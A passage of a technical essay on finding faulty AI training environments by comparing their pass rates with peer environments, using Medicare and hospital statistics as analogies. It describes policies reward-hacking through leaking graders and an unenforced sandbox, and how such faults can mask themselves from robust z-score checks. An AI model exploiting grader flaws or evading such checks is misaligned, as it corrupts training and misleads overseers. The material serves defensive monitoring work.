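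Labels can also be wrong. ICD10monitor's *Are Your Doctors Who They Say They Are?* gives the example of an electrophysiologist, a heart rhythm specialist, whom Medicare has listed as a general cardiologist. Three codes for checking heart devices make up about 1.5% of the procedures reported by cardiologists and just over 14% of those reported by electrophysiologists, so the doctor looks suspicious among cardiologists but normal among electrophysiologists. Its author, the consultant Frank Cohen, writes that just over 10% of the tens of thousands of physicians he had assessed had the wrong specialty in at least one of two federal databases. These physicians may not be typical of all doctors, but mistakes are easy to make because doctors report their own specialty. *Evaluation of a Physician Peer-Benchmarking Intervention for Practice Variability and Costs* notes that this need not match their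 board certification.

Such errors waste investigators' time. Some of Medicare's predictive models have high false-positive rates, and *Characteristics of Physicians Excluded From US Medicare and State Public Insurance Programs* describes regulators devoting substantial resources to investigating doctors who had done nothing wrong. It suggests accounting for factors such as specialty and region.

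A label like "software" is as broad as the ophthalmology code. Narrower labels, such as "repair a bug" and "build a program from a specification", would solve the problem in the invented example. Someone other than the supplier should assign them, because a supplier could hide an unusual pass rate by choosing a label under which it looks normal. However, each split makes the peer groups smaller, and even a narrow label can cover both a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one.

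### Environments with similar past curves

Another option is to ignore labels and choose peers whose pass rates moved alike in the past, which is the idea behind peer group analysis. This method needs a series of pass rates from earlier checkpoints, or from an earlier model trained on the same environments.

Matching environments by how their scores have moved in the past can find peers that their labels wouldn't suggest. For example, scores on a spreadsheet environment and a database environment may rise together for most of a run because both depend on the same skill. If one score then jumps and the other doesn't, the jump is worth investigating, even if the environments belong to different task families.

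The method detects departures from the past, so it may miss an environment that was faulty from the beginning. Suppose the 24% build had an exploit that the policy found almost immediately, and its early pass rates were 15% and 20%. Its past would resemble that of the bug-fixing environments, so they would become its peers and it would look normal among them. With only four or five checkpoints, environments can also match by coincidence. An environment that joins late has no past to match, unless an earlier model trained on it.

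### Environments with similar tasks

The developer can also compare environments by the content of their tasks, using the instructions, the files, the grader's code and the list of tools. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Averaging these lists over an environment's tasks gives the environment a position, and its peers are the environments nearest to it.

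This method needs no rollouts, so it works for new environments. It also doesn't depend on the policy's success. If the nearest neighbours of an environment labelled "bug fixing" are build tasks, the label is probably wrong.

Tasks with similar wording can differ in difficulty. "Fix the error in this compiler" and "write this compiler" share most of their vocabulary, but one may be far harder. Also, if a supplier uses the same template for all its instructions, an embedding model may put its spreadsheet tasks closer to its own web tasks than to other suppliers' spreadsheet tasks. Removing the template text before embedding helps, and so does checking how many of the nearest environments come from the same supplier.

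Automatic groups can also be unstable. *Calculation of Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (Gettel, Bagshaw and colleagues, 2024) mentions this drawback of an earlier proposal to cluster US hospitals, since the number of clusters and their members could change every year. Similarly, adding ten environments could change the peers of an old one, so a flag on it might appear or disappear even though it had not changed. It is better to fix the groups for a whole run and save the list of peers with each result.

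### Predicting a pass rate from attributes

Some relevant attributes, such as how long a task takes, vary by degree. The US programme that penalises hospitals for readmissions shows how using one such attribute improves a comparison, and what the comparison can still miss.

Medicare pays a hospital up to 3% less if too many of its patients return within 30 days. The programme uses an excess readmission ratio for each of several conditions. HHS's *Impact File User Guide* (2017) defines this ratio as the number of readmissions predicted at the hospital divided by the number expected at an average hospital, given the patients' risk factors. Until fiscal year 2018, the threshold was 1 for every hospital. The risk factors did not include poverty, and the penalties fell disproportionately on hospitals with many poor patients.

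Since fiscal year 2019, hospitals have been divided into five peer groups of about equal size, based on their share of stays by patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. The share is below 13.70% in the first group and above 30.98% in the fifth. Each hospital's threshold is now the median ratio in its group. McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty Status*, applied the old and new rules to the same 3,173 hospitals, using four medical conditions. The new rule freed 217 hospitals from a penalty and imposed one on 89 others. In the group with the largest share of poor patients, the share of hospitals penalized fell from 91.6% to 77.6%.

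Whether the new rule is fairer depends on why those hospitals have more readmissions. If it's because poor patients are sicker and have less support at home, the group median removes an unfair handicap. If some of the hospitals also provide worse care, the median makes worse care the standard for the group. Readmission rates alone can't distinguish between these cases. Similarly, low pass rates alone can't show whether a group of long builds is difficult or has broken tests.

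Sharp group boundaries also give nearly identical hospitals different thresholds. A hospital whose share of poor patients is 18.40% belongs to the second group, and one at 18.41% belongs to the third. Grouping by a single attribute also corrects only for differences related to that attribute. *Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* examined a distortion related to the share of patients with private Medicare plans. Correcting it would redistribute about $297 million in penalties a year under the peer groups, 4.6% more than without them. The peer groups didn't help because that share was only modestly correlated with the share of poor patients.

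Regression avoids the boundaries and can use several attributes at once:

logit(p) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + e

Here p is an environment's pass rate, the x's are its attributes, and the developer estimates a and the b's from the other environments. The residual e is the actual logit minus the predicted one, and a large residual is a reason to investigate. leehanchung's *The Training Grounds* lists many differences between environments, including the kind of task, the tools, the turn limit (5 or 600, for example) and whether actions in one task affect later ones. Graders also differ, from an exact match with a known answer to another model's judgement. Any of these attributes could be used as an x.

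For example, suppose that bug-fixing tasks take an expert half an hour and have a typical pass rate of 30%, and that each doubling of the expert's time lowers the logit of the pass rate by 0.6. The predicted pass rate is then 23% for a 45-minute build and 3.7% for an eight-hour build, which is four doublings. The label "build from scratch" doesn't distinguish between the two, but the difference matters for judging the 24% environment. If the task is a small text parser that an expert could write in 45 minutes, the pass rate is about what we would expect. If it is a compiler that takes eight hours, the residual is over 2, which is very large.

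When expected values are predicted from attributes, the same number can also be suspicious in one case and normal in another. In *Data mining application to healthcare fraud detection*, one hospital's share of patients with complications looked suspiciously high because the hospital had no clear specialisation in heart failure.

The attributes must be ones that a fault cannot change, or the regression may predict the fault's effect and the environment will not look unusual. The actual length of a rollout is a bad choice because a policy that finds a shortcut will have shorter rollouts and a higher pass rate. If short tasks are usually easy, the regression will predict that higher pass rate. The time limit or an expert's estimate is safer because neither depends on what the policy does. The supplier's name is also a poor attribute because the regression's predictions would then include the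 effect of any fault shared by all of a supplier's environments.

The main practical limit on how many attributes a developer can use is the number of environments. Fourteen environments can support about one or two attributes. A set of 147 can support more, but a combination like "eight-hour build graded by a model" may still occur only once, and then the prediction relies on adding up effects estimated from quite different environments.

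### Letting small groups borrow from large ones

A hierarchical model is a compromise between treating each group alone and pooling everything. It assumes that environments vary within their groups and that the groups vary around an overall average. When a group has few members, the model relies more on the overall average. The estimate for a group, in logits, is

w × (group average) + (1 − w) × (overall average), with w = n / (n + τ²/ω²)

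where n is the number of environments in the group, τ is the standard deviation within groups, and ω is the standard deviation between the groups' true averages. This version leaves out measurement error. With many environments, w is close to 1 and the group mostly speaks for itself.

Suppose τ and ω are equal and the overall average corresponds to a pass rate of 29%. If the 24% build had only one peer, at 3%, w would be one half and the model would predict a 10% pass rate for builds. With all four peers, whose average on the logit scale corresponds to 3.3%, w is 0.8 and the predicted rate is 5.3%.

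This makes sense if the families resemble each other, but here the overall average mostly reflects bug fixing, so the original mistake remains in a milder form. In the case with one peer, an environment with a 24% pass rate would seem much less unusual than it should. It would be better to base the estimate for builds partly on other long tasks, such as long research tasks, than on everything called software.

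Borrowing information about the spread is often safer. Four builds are too few to show reliably how much sound builds vary. If bug-fixing environments vary by a similar amount on the logit scale, we can estimate the spread from all 13 environments, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.33. The 24% environment is 2.2 above the average of the other builds on that scale, or nearly seven standard deviations.

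The readmissions programme also adjusts each hospital's own number for reliability, which moves the number for a hospital with few patients towards the average. This protects small hospitals from being penalised for bad luck, but it can hide one that is performing badly. A developer looking for defects should apply the adjustment to the peers and leave the tested environment's pass rate alone. If that pass rate is too uncertain, the developer can run more rollouts to make it more precise.

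Like regression, this method needs enough data. Two families provide almost no information about how much families differ in general, so ω would be mostly a guess. Avalon-M1's eight sectors would be a little better.

### Never choose peers by the value under test

Suppose we chose as peers the four environments whose pass rates are closest to that of the 24% build. Their pass rates would be 24, 25, 27 and 19%, and the build would look normal. So would any other environment, except one at the far end of the range, because we would have selected its peers for having similar pass rates.

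The mistake is easy to make indirectly. In Cohen's example, the doctor's billing for heart devices both attracts suspicion and makes the doctor look like an electrophysiologist. If Medicare assigned specialties by billing patterns, a cardiologist who billed for fictitious device checks would be classified as an electrophysiologist, and the billing would look normal. To avoid this, Medicare would need separate evidence of the specialty, such as a certificate. For an environment, the instructions and tools provide such evidence.

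Past curves need more care, since they consist of the same measure at an earlier time. The developer should use curves from one period to choose peers and test the environment in a later one. If the measure is learning speed, matching environments on their pass rate at the last checkpoint also partly matches them on speed, because that pass rate is part of the speed calculation.

The baseline should also exclude the environment being tested. On the logit scale, the average of all five builds corresponds to 5.1%, compared with 3.3% without the 24% build. Analysts should not remove a peer just because it makes a result look odd. There may be good reasons to exclude an environment, such as a crash rate of 30%, but analysts should set the rule before anyone sees the comparison.

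### Is a large group better than a similar one?

Adding peers reduces the effect of chance but can introduce environments that differ from the one under test. If b is the average difference between the peers and a sound environment of the tested kind, the expected squared error of the peer average is

b² + τ²/n

In this example, the similarity of the peers matters much more than their number. For the four builds, taking b as zero and τ as 0.33, the typical error is 0.33 / √4, or about 0.17 on the logit scale. Using all 13 other environments reduces the second term, but their average is 1.7 above that of the four builds, so the error becomes about ten times as large. Going from four peers to 13 reduces the error only if b for the larger group is below about 0.14, which is roughly three percentage points at a pass rate of 30%.

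Medicare has had to make the same choice. *Medicare Physician Feedback Program* (2011), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined reports that compared doctors' costs and quality of care. Each doctor needed at least 30 peers in the same specialty and area. Of 9,189 doctors in the sample, 1,733 had enough patients, and 1,645 of those also had enough peers. Medicare then proposed to lower the minimum to 15 peers. GAO objected that Medicare had not done the statistical analysis to know what minimum would be reliable, according to Medical Economics' *Physician feedback reports need revamping, GAO says*.

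A minimum of 30 would be useless for Avalon-M1. Only Software & IT has that many environments, and it is too mixed to serve as a group. It makes more sense to ask how precisely the available peers predict the tested environment. If their logits follow a roughly normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for one more environment is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the peers' logits and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the four builds, t is 3.18 and the interval runs from 0.8% to 13%. That is wide, but 24% is clearly outside it. With only two peers, at 3% and 5%, t is 12.7 and the interval runs from about 0.01% to 93%. Two peers therefore say almost nothing, even when they agree closely with each other.

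This calculation assumes that the peers are sound. With so few of them, one undetected defect could widen the interval enough to hide another.

### When the peers have the same fault

A fault that most of the peers share becomes the norm, and even a minority of faulty peers shifts the median. Suppose a fraction f of an environment's peers have a fault that raises their pass rates above those of all the sound peers. If f is below one half, the peers' median pass rate falls at the quantile 0.5 / (1 − f) of the sound peers. That is the 67th percentile when a quarter of the peers are faulty and the 75th when a third are.

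The nine bug-fixing environments have a median pass rate of 30%. If the group gains three faulty environments with pass rates of 60%, the median rises only to 32%. If it gains nine, the median rises to 49%. A tenth faulty environment at 60% would then be only as far from the median as a sound one at 38%.

Environments from one supplier are likely to share faults because they share authors, templates and grading code. A reasonable precaution is to limit each supplier to a quarter of the peers. This limit is a judgement, based on how little the median moves when a supplier's share is below it. Comparing an environment separately with its supplier's other environments and with those from other suppliers also helps. If it matches the first group but not the second, the supplier's whole range may have a fault, or the supplier may just make harder or easier tasks.

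The cap isn't always possible. Zarov and colleagues built most of their environments in-house, so a strict cap would leave many environments without enough peers. The best alternative is to apply the cap to whatever the environments really have in common, such as the team that wrote them or the code that grades them. Asking another developer for its pass rates may not help either, because it may have bought the same faulty environment. Barber and Denain report that some suppliers sell the same environments to several AI developers, and that an exclusive contract costs about four to five times as much.

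Even environments from different suppliers can use the same components. In the Avalon-M1 run, one model, GLM-5.2, graded all the tasks that used a written rubric, so any weakness in its grading could affect them all. Environments could also grade the same work again when the policy resubmitted it. The developers fixed this problem in the shared software kit, and 48 environments adopted the new version.

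The build environments had a shared weakness as well. A sandbox was supposed to prevent a program from calling other software while the grader ran it, but the sandbox never worked, and the grader silently ran programs without it. Exploiting a weakness like this might raise the pass rate in one build environment first, making it an outlier. If the policy then learns to use the exploit in the other build environments, their pass rates rise too and the outlier disappears. Comparisons should therefore be made early and saved, since they can show an outlier that later ones would miss.

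Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a fault that would have been very hard to find by comparing environments with their peers. A technical error gave the reward code access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before giving an answer. Anthropic tries to avoid this because a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to write reasoning that looks good. The error affected about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, all in three sub-domains: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments.

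Comparing an office environment with other office environments would probably not have revealed that its reward code could see the model's reasoning, since the others likely had the same error. The error also may not have changed any pass rates. A test that checks the final spreadsheet gives the same result whether or not the reward code can see the reasoning. In some cases, the reward came from a preference model, which scores answers by how good they seem, and there the reasoning could have influenced the score. But a small rise across a whole sub-domain would look as if its tasks were slightly easier. Comparing with earlier models might not have helped either, because the same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The direct way to find such an error is to check what information each grader receives.

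### Repeating the comparison with different peers

No definition of peers is reliable enough to use alone, and the choice of definition affects the result. Gettel and colleagues calculated the official star ratings of 3,076 US hospitals with and without peer groups. The groups were based on how many of five categories of quality measures a hospital had reported on sufficiently, and contained 194, 462 and 2,420 hospitals. Grouping changed the ratings of 585 hospitals (19%), each by one star. All the changes were increases in the group of 2,420 and decreases in the group of 462. The researchers did not test which ratings were more accurate.

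So the developer should run the comparison with several definitions and report all the results. Private health insurers do something like this. GAO (2014) found that the insurers it examined compared groups of doctors with multiple benchmarks, including the average of their peers. Medicare used only the national average. Health Data Management's *CMS Should Expand Medicare Physician Performance Benchmarks, Says GAO* reports that this prevented doctors from seeing how they compared with others in their area.

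For the 24% build, the results would be as follows, if its task takes an expert eight hours:

| Peers | Expected pass rate | Is 24% unusual? |
|---|---|---|
| The other 13 software environments | 25% (median) | No |
| The other four builds | 3.5% (median) | Yes |
| Regression on expert time | 3.7% | Yes |
| Hierarchical model | 5.3% | Yes |

Asking why one result differs is more useful than taking a majority vote, because the three results that agree all depend on the assumption that long builds are hard. Here the first group's result differs because the group contains mostly bug-fixing environments, which justifies ignoring it. An environment that is unusual for its label but normal for its content may have the wrong label. If an environment is unusual only when compared with other suppliers' environments, the developer should examine its supplier's other work.

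The developer has to choose the definitions before looking at the results. Otherwise, someone who suspects an environment can keep trying groups until one makes it look bad, and someone who wants to keep it can search for a group that makes it look good. Letting others check the groups is also worthwhile. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, each hospital can see its peer group and the group's medians, and has 30 days to request corrections to the calculation before it affects the hospital's payments. A supplier shown the list of peers might point out that its "bug-fixing" environment requires a complete rewrite.

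### Reporting that there are no adequate peers

Some environments will have no good comparison. The four in Industrials & Infrastructure have at most three peers each within their sector, and those peers may share nothing else with them. Software that always returns a score will still score these environments, and the result may look as precise as a score based on 20 close matches.

Medicare's billing reports have a separate result for doctors with insufficient data, alongside "significantly higher", "higher" and a result for those who aren't above their peers, according to Retina Today and ACAAI. An environment report should similarly include a "no adequate peers" result. This would apply when the prediction interval is so wide that even a serious defect would fall inside it, when the supplier cap leaves too few environments, or when the closest matches in content are still clearly different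 kinds of task.

An environment with no suitable peers should not count as having passed. Otherwise, the most unusual environments would receive the least scrutiny, and a supplier could avoid the comparison by making something unlike anything else. A person should inspect these environments directly, starting with those that account for a large share of the training. The developer can still compare each one with its own history, and look for peers again when similar environments arrive.

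## Scoring one measure with robust z-scores

Once an environment has suitable peers, the developer needs a number for how far it lies from them. The ordinary z-score measures this in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / s

Here x is the environment's value, such as its pass rate, and the mean and the standard deviation s are calculated from the whole group. Analysts often treat a score above 3 or below -3 as an outlier, because only about one value in 370 from a normal distribution falls that far from the mean.

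Suppose the nine bug-fixing environments from the earlier example have two more peers, whose graders leak the expected answer to the policy. At the end of training, the original nine have pass rates of 19, 24, 25, 27, 30, 31, 33, 34 and 38%, and the two leaking environments have pass rates of 66 and 71%.

The mean is 36.2% and the standard deviation is 16.8 points, so the two leaking environments have z-scores of about 1.8 and 2.1. The nine sound environments alone have a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 5.8 points, and with those figures the leaking environments would have z-scores of 6.3 and 7.2. The leaks raised the mean and almost tripled the standard deviation, which made the leaking environments look normal. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, call this masking. They also describe swamping, where outliers distort the figures so much that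 good values look abnormal.

A worse leak would not have been easier to find, because no z-score in a group of n values can exceed (n − 1) / √n, as Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) point out in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*. The limit is 2.85 for ten values, so a cut-off of 3 can never flag anything in a group that size. For eleven values the limit is 3.02, but if two values are equally extreme, neither can score more than 2.02. Rousseeuw and Hubert give an example with five measurements of a length, four of them close to 6.3 and one recorded as 63.1 because of a misplaced decimal point. The wrong value has a z-score of 1.79, the highest possible in a group of five.

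### The robust version

The robust z-score replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

For the eleven environments, the calculation is:

1. The median pass rate is 31%.
2. The distances from 31%, in points, are 12, 7, 6, 4, 1, 0, 2, 3, 7, 35 and 40.
3. In order, these are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 12, 35 and 40. The middle one is 6, so the MAD is 6.
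4. The environment at 66% scores 0.6745 × 35 / 6, or 3.9. The one at 71% scores 0.6745 × 40 / 6, or 4.5.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest investigating any value with a score above 3.5 or below −3.5, so this version flags both leaking environments. The most extreme of the sound environments, at 19%, scores −1.3.

Multiplying by 0.6745 makes a robust score of 2 mean roughly what an ordinary z-score of 2 means. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Some software multiplies the MAD by 1.4826 instead, which gives the same result because 1.4826 is 1 / 0.6745. *LaRA* (2026), which describes a way to find contaminated data in reinforcement learning, uses this form so that its scores read like ordinary z-scores. Applying both constants, or neither, changes every score by about a third or more, so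 it is worth checking which form a program uses.

### What the breakdown point guarantees

The median and the MAD resist outliers because they have a high breakdown point, which Iglewicz and Hoaglin define as the largest share of the data that someone could replace with arbitrary values without making the estimate infinite. The share is zero for the mean and the standard deviation, since one sufficiently extreme value can move them any distance. It is five elevenths, or 45%, for the median of eleven values, and it approaches 50% as the group grows.

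This guarantee keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate can still be wrong. *Robust normality transformation and outlier detection in diverse distributions* (2025) warns that outliers raise the MAD and, if they are mostly on one side, also shift the median. Here, the nine sound environments have a median of 30% and a MAD of 4, and including the two leaks raises these to 31% and 6.

Suppose three more of the eleven graders leaked, raising the environments at 33, 34 and 38% to 60, 63 and 68%. Five of eleven is still within the breakdown point, and the median stays at 31%. But the MAD doubles to 12 and the highest score in the group is only 2.2, so the method would miss all five leaks.

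### The same environments on three scales

Pass rates are easier to compare as logits, for the reasons given earlier, so the developer should repeat the calculation on that scale. The developer should also score learning speed. Suppose the policy completed the same number of training rollouts in each environment, so the gains in logits can be compared directly. The table gives the starting pass rates and all the results.

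| Start (%) | End (%) | Ordinary z, end rate | Robust z, end rate | Robust z, logit of end rate | Gain in logits | Robust z, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | −1.0 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0.75 | −0.9 |
| 8 | 24 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 25 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.64 | −1.1 |
| 12 | 27 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.00 | −0.4 |
| 11 | 30 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.24 | 0.1 |
| 16 | 31 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 | −0.7 |
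| 13 | 33 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 18 | 34 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −0.7 |
| 14 | 38 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.3 |
| 14 | 66 (leak) | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.48 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 71 (leak) | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.89 | 3.4 |

On the logit scale, which stretches differences between low pass rates, the environment at 66% falls below the cut-off. Its distance from the median is 5.8 times the MAD in percentage points, but only 4.9 times in logits.

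The gains have a median of 1.19 and a MAD of 0.33, and neither leaking environment reaches a robust z-score of 3.5. Learning speed varied considerably across the sound environments, so the MAD is large compared with the extra gain from the leaks.

The robust score flags zero, one or two environments, depending on the measure and the scale. But the two leaking environments rank first and second in every column, with a wide gap before the third. In small groups like this one, the ranking is more dependable than the cut-off.

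### Where 3.5 comes from

Iglewicz and Hoaglin based their cut-off on simulated samples from a normal distribution with no real outliers. With ten values per sample, a cut-off of 3.41 falsely labelled at least one value in about 10% of samples, and a cut-off of 4.19 did so in 5%. With 40 values per sample, the cut-offs for 10% and 5% were 3.22 and 3.60. The book describes these percentages as shares of observations, but the numbers only make sense as shares of samples. A developer who scores 15 groups of ten on two measures can therefore expect false flags in nearly three of the 30 comparisons, even if every environment is sound.

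Small groups need a higher cut-off because their MAD is unreliable. The MAD's efficiency on normal data is about 37%, according to *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026), so it needs about 2.7 times as many values as the standard deviation to estimate the spread equally precisely. It is also biased in small samples, and *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) calculated corrections for samples of up to 100 values. A cut-off simulated from uncorrected scores already accounts for this bias, so it should not be used with corrected scores.

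Other cut-offs are reasonable if the score is only used to decide where to look first. Rousseeuw and Hubert use 2.5, which would catch both leaks in all three robust columns of the table but would also raise more false flags in other groups. *Computational surveillance of Colombian public pharmaceutical procurement using public administrative data* uses a cut-off as low as 1.5 to choose contracts for audit, and accepts that some of them will be unusual but legitimate.

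The ranking can also replace the cut-off. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes how England's hospital regulator, the Healthcare Commission, checked hospitals' declarations that they met official standards. The Commission combined z-scores with judgements about data quality, ranked the hospital trusts, and inspected the top 10% and a random sample of the rest. In 2006, inspectors rejected 26% of the declarations they checked at the high-risk trusts and 13% at the randomly chosen ones. The ranking helped inspectors find problems, but trusts further down the list had many too.

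Some environment always ranks first, even if every environment is sound, so the size of the scores still matters. A top score of 1.2 is much less interesting than a top score of 3.4 followed by a score of 0.3.

The scores in the table include each environment in its own baseline, as Iglewicz and Hoaglin's formula does. Leaving it out is generally better when comparing an environment with its peers, and it raises the leaks' scores for learning speed from 2.6 and 3.4 to 4.0 and 5.2. But sound environments at the edge of the group also score higher, so a cut-off of 3.5 would no longer have the false-flag rate found in the simulations. A developer who prefers this version would need to simulate a new cut-off for the group sizes in use.

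### Saturated groups and a MAD of zero

Late in training, the policy may pass nearly every task in a family. Suppose that six of eleven environments are at 100% and the others are at 99, 99, 98, 97 and 90%. More than half of the distances from the median are zero, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. The environments at 99% and 90% both get infinite scores, so the scores can't even rank them. Software may return an error or a missing value instead, and a program that skips missing values will flag none of the environments and give no warning. A MAD just above zero is harder to notice, and it produces scores of 20 or 50 for differences too small to matter.

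Sagenschneider (2026), in *Complexity concentration as a god-class and god-method detector*, ran into this problem when using the 3.5 rule to find overly complex code. On one measure, more than half of all methods had the lowest possible value, and the MAD was usable in only 34% of code repositories. In the others, Sagenschneider replaced it with the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the middle. For a normal distribution this is 0.798 standard deviations, so the score becomes:

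0.798 × (x − median) / mean absolute deviation

In the saturated group, the environments at 99% now score −0.5 and the one at 90% scores −5.2. This restores a sensible ranking, but the mean absolute deviation has a breakdown point of zero, so extreme values can again inflate it and mask outliers. It is better to compare the environments on a checkpoint from before the family saturated, if the developer has one. Converting to logits doesn't help, because equal pass rates have equal logits.

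### Skewed groups

The 3.5 rule assumes that sound environments have roughly symmetric values, which is often untrue in difficult families. Suppose nine sound environments have pass rates of 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 13 and 22%. The median is 4% and the MAD is 2 percentage points, so the environment at 22% scores 6.1, although it is only the end of a long tail. On the logit scale it scores 1.8.

Skew is easy to see in a plot of the scores, because most of the flags fall on one side and the values spread out gradually with no clear gap. A very high number of flags is another sign. In Sagenschneider's test, the rule flagged 10.6% of Java files, whereas a normal distribution would put about one value in 2,000 beyond 3.5. A boxplot rule that adjusts for skew flagged only 2.1%, but of the five rules compared, it agreed least with an established tool for finding oversized classes, because it missed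 more of them.

The logit is a sensible default for pass rates, but it cannot make every group symmetric. It also removed one flag in the main example. The developer should choose the scale, like the peer groups, before seeing the scores.

### Few rollouts and unequal precision

The formula treats every pass rate as equally reliable. If some environments have 640 rollouts and others have 24, the ones with 24 will often appear at both ends of the ranking by chance. A developer can check for this by seeing whether the most extreme environments also have the fewest rollouts, or by repeating the measurement and seeing whether the same environments are the most extreme again.

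Dividing each environment's distance from the median by its own sampling error would flag too many sound environments. In the main example, with 640 independent rollouts per environment, the sampling error of the logit at a pass rate of 31% is 0.086. By that measure, the environment at 38% is 3.6 standard errors above the median and the one at 19% is 7.6 below it. Four of the nine sound environments would be more than three standard errors away, and more rollouts would push others past that threshold.

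These environments have different true pass rates because some bugs are harder to fix than others. Their measured pass rates therefore vary more than chance alone would explain, which statisticians call over-dispersion. Spiegelhalter and colleagues list possible causes of the same pattern in hospitals, including poor adjustment for patients' risks, differences in policy, and real differences in the quality of care. They also note that with very large numbers of patients, even trivial differences become statistically significant.

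Their remedy, based on work that Spiegelhalter published in 2005, is to include both kinds of variation in the denominator:

z = (y − t) / √(s² + τ²)

For environments, y is the logit of the pass rate and t is the group's median logit. The term s is the sampling error the environment would have, given its number of rollouts, if its true pass rate were typical of the group. If the policy attempts each task several times, s also needs the correction for repeated attempts. The last term, τ, is the standard deviation of the true logits of sound environments.

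A simple estimate of τ starts with the total spread, which is MAD / 0.6745, and removes the part due to sampling:

τ² = (MAD / 0.6745)² − s²

If the result is negative, τ is zero. This works when most of the group has similar numbers of rollouts. In the main example, the total spread is 0.443 and s is 0.086, so τ is 0.434. Nearly all the variation comes from differences between the environments, so the scores hardly change. But if the pass rate of 71% came from only 24 rollouts, s for that environment would be 0.44 and its score would fall from 3.8 to 2.7. The environment would still deserve attention, but the first step would be to run more rollouts.

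Spiegelhalter and colleagues use a different method, Winsorising, to stop outliers from inflating τ. They move the most extreme z-scores (for example, the top and bottom 10%) in to a less extreme value and estimate τ from the result. This suits a set of 168 hospital trusts, where it changes about 17 scores at each end, but the MAD is safer for small groups. In a group of eleven, Winsorising changes only one score at each end. The environment at 71% moves down to the level of the one at 66%, and both still inflate the estimate. With distances measured from the median, τ comes out at 0.69 and the two leaks score 2.1 and 2.5, so they mask themselves again.

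Sampling error matters more for learning speed, because both checkpoints contribute error. With 640 independent rollouts at each checkpoint, the error of a typical gain in the example is about 0.15 logits. With 64 rollouts, it would be 0.47, almost as large as the observed spread of 0.50, and the developer could say very little about in which environments the model really learned faster.

### Funnel plots

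A funnel plot shows pass rate against the number of rollouts, with limits that narrow as rollouts increase. Abel and Elliott (2019) illustrate the shape with 200 simulated organisations that all have a true score of 80%. The observed scores vary widely around 80% in small samples and less as samples grow. The table gives limits for the eleven environments at three standard deviations from the median, assuming independent rollouts.

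| Rollouts | Limits from sampling error alone | Limits including variation between environments |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11% to 63% | 7% to 74% |
| 640 | 26% to 37% | 11% to 63% |
| 6,400 | 29% to 33% | 11% to 62% |

Going from 640 to 6,400 rollouts barely changes the second set of limits. To tighten them further, the developer would need peers that are more alike.

Another option is to multiply every sampling error by the same factor, which widens the whole funnel in proportion. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally prefer to add τ², because in practice the spread among large institutions stops narrowing. The choice can change which institutions are flagged. When they compared death rates after emergency admissions in 2006, Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust later notorious for poor care, was above the upper limit under the additive method but not under the multiplicative one. Clinical trials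 also use scores adjusted for over-dispersion, which are the default in the software that *Good Statistical Monitoring* describes for finding trial sites at risk of problems.

Careful adjustments can still flag different outliers. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) compared an over-dispersion correction with two models that let hospitals' true performance vary. For heart surgery at 41 hospitals, the methods together flagged three outliers but agreed on only one. For a procedure to open blocked arteries at 88 hospitals, they flagged seven and agreed on two. The methods gave generally similar p-values, but small differences near the cut-off changed which hospitals counted as outliers. This is another reason to look at the scores themselves.

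### High scores and low scores

Medicare's billing reports flag doctors who bill too much, but an environment's pass rate can be suspiciously high or low, since a leaking grader raises it and an impossible task lowers it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, in an audit of coding tasks that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

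Neither kind of score identifies the cause. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) discarded coding tasks that a strong model always passed or always failed, because the result could reflect the task's difficulty or a defect such as weak tests or missing requirements. An environment's score is ambiguous in the same way, even when it is high, as Rajan's results showed.

The lower end also needs a different threshold. With the median and MAD of the main example, an environment with a pass rate of 0% scores −3.48 when pass rates are measured in percentage points, so a cut-off of 3.5 can't flag any environment for a low pass rate. On the logit scale, the same cut-off would flag anything below about 9%. For learning speed, an environment where the policy made no progress would score only −2.4. Ranking the two ends separately and inspecting a few environments from each keeps impossible tasks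 from being missed because environments with leaks have more extreme scores.

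## Following learning curves with peer group analysis

A robust z-score compares environments at a single moment, so it can miss an environment whose pass rate is ordinary for its group but no longer moves with those it used to resemble. Peer group analysis, which Bolton and Hand proposed in 2001, is meant to find this kind of change. The analyst finds accounts that behaved alike in the past and watches for one that starts to behave differently from the others. In their review a year later, Bolton and Hand suggested using the method to detect money laundering.

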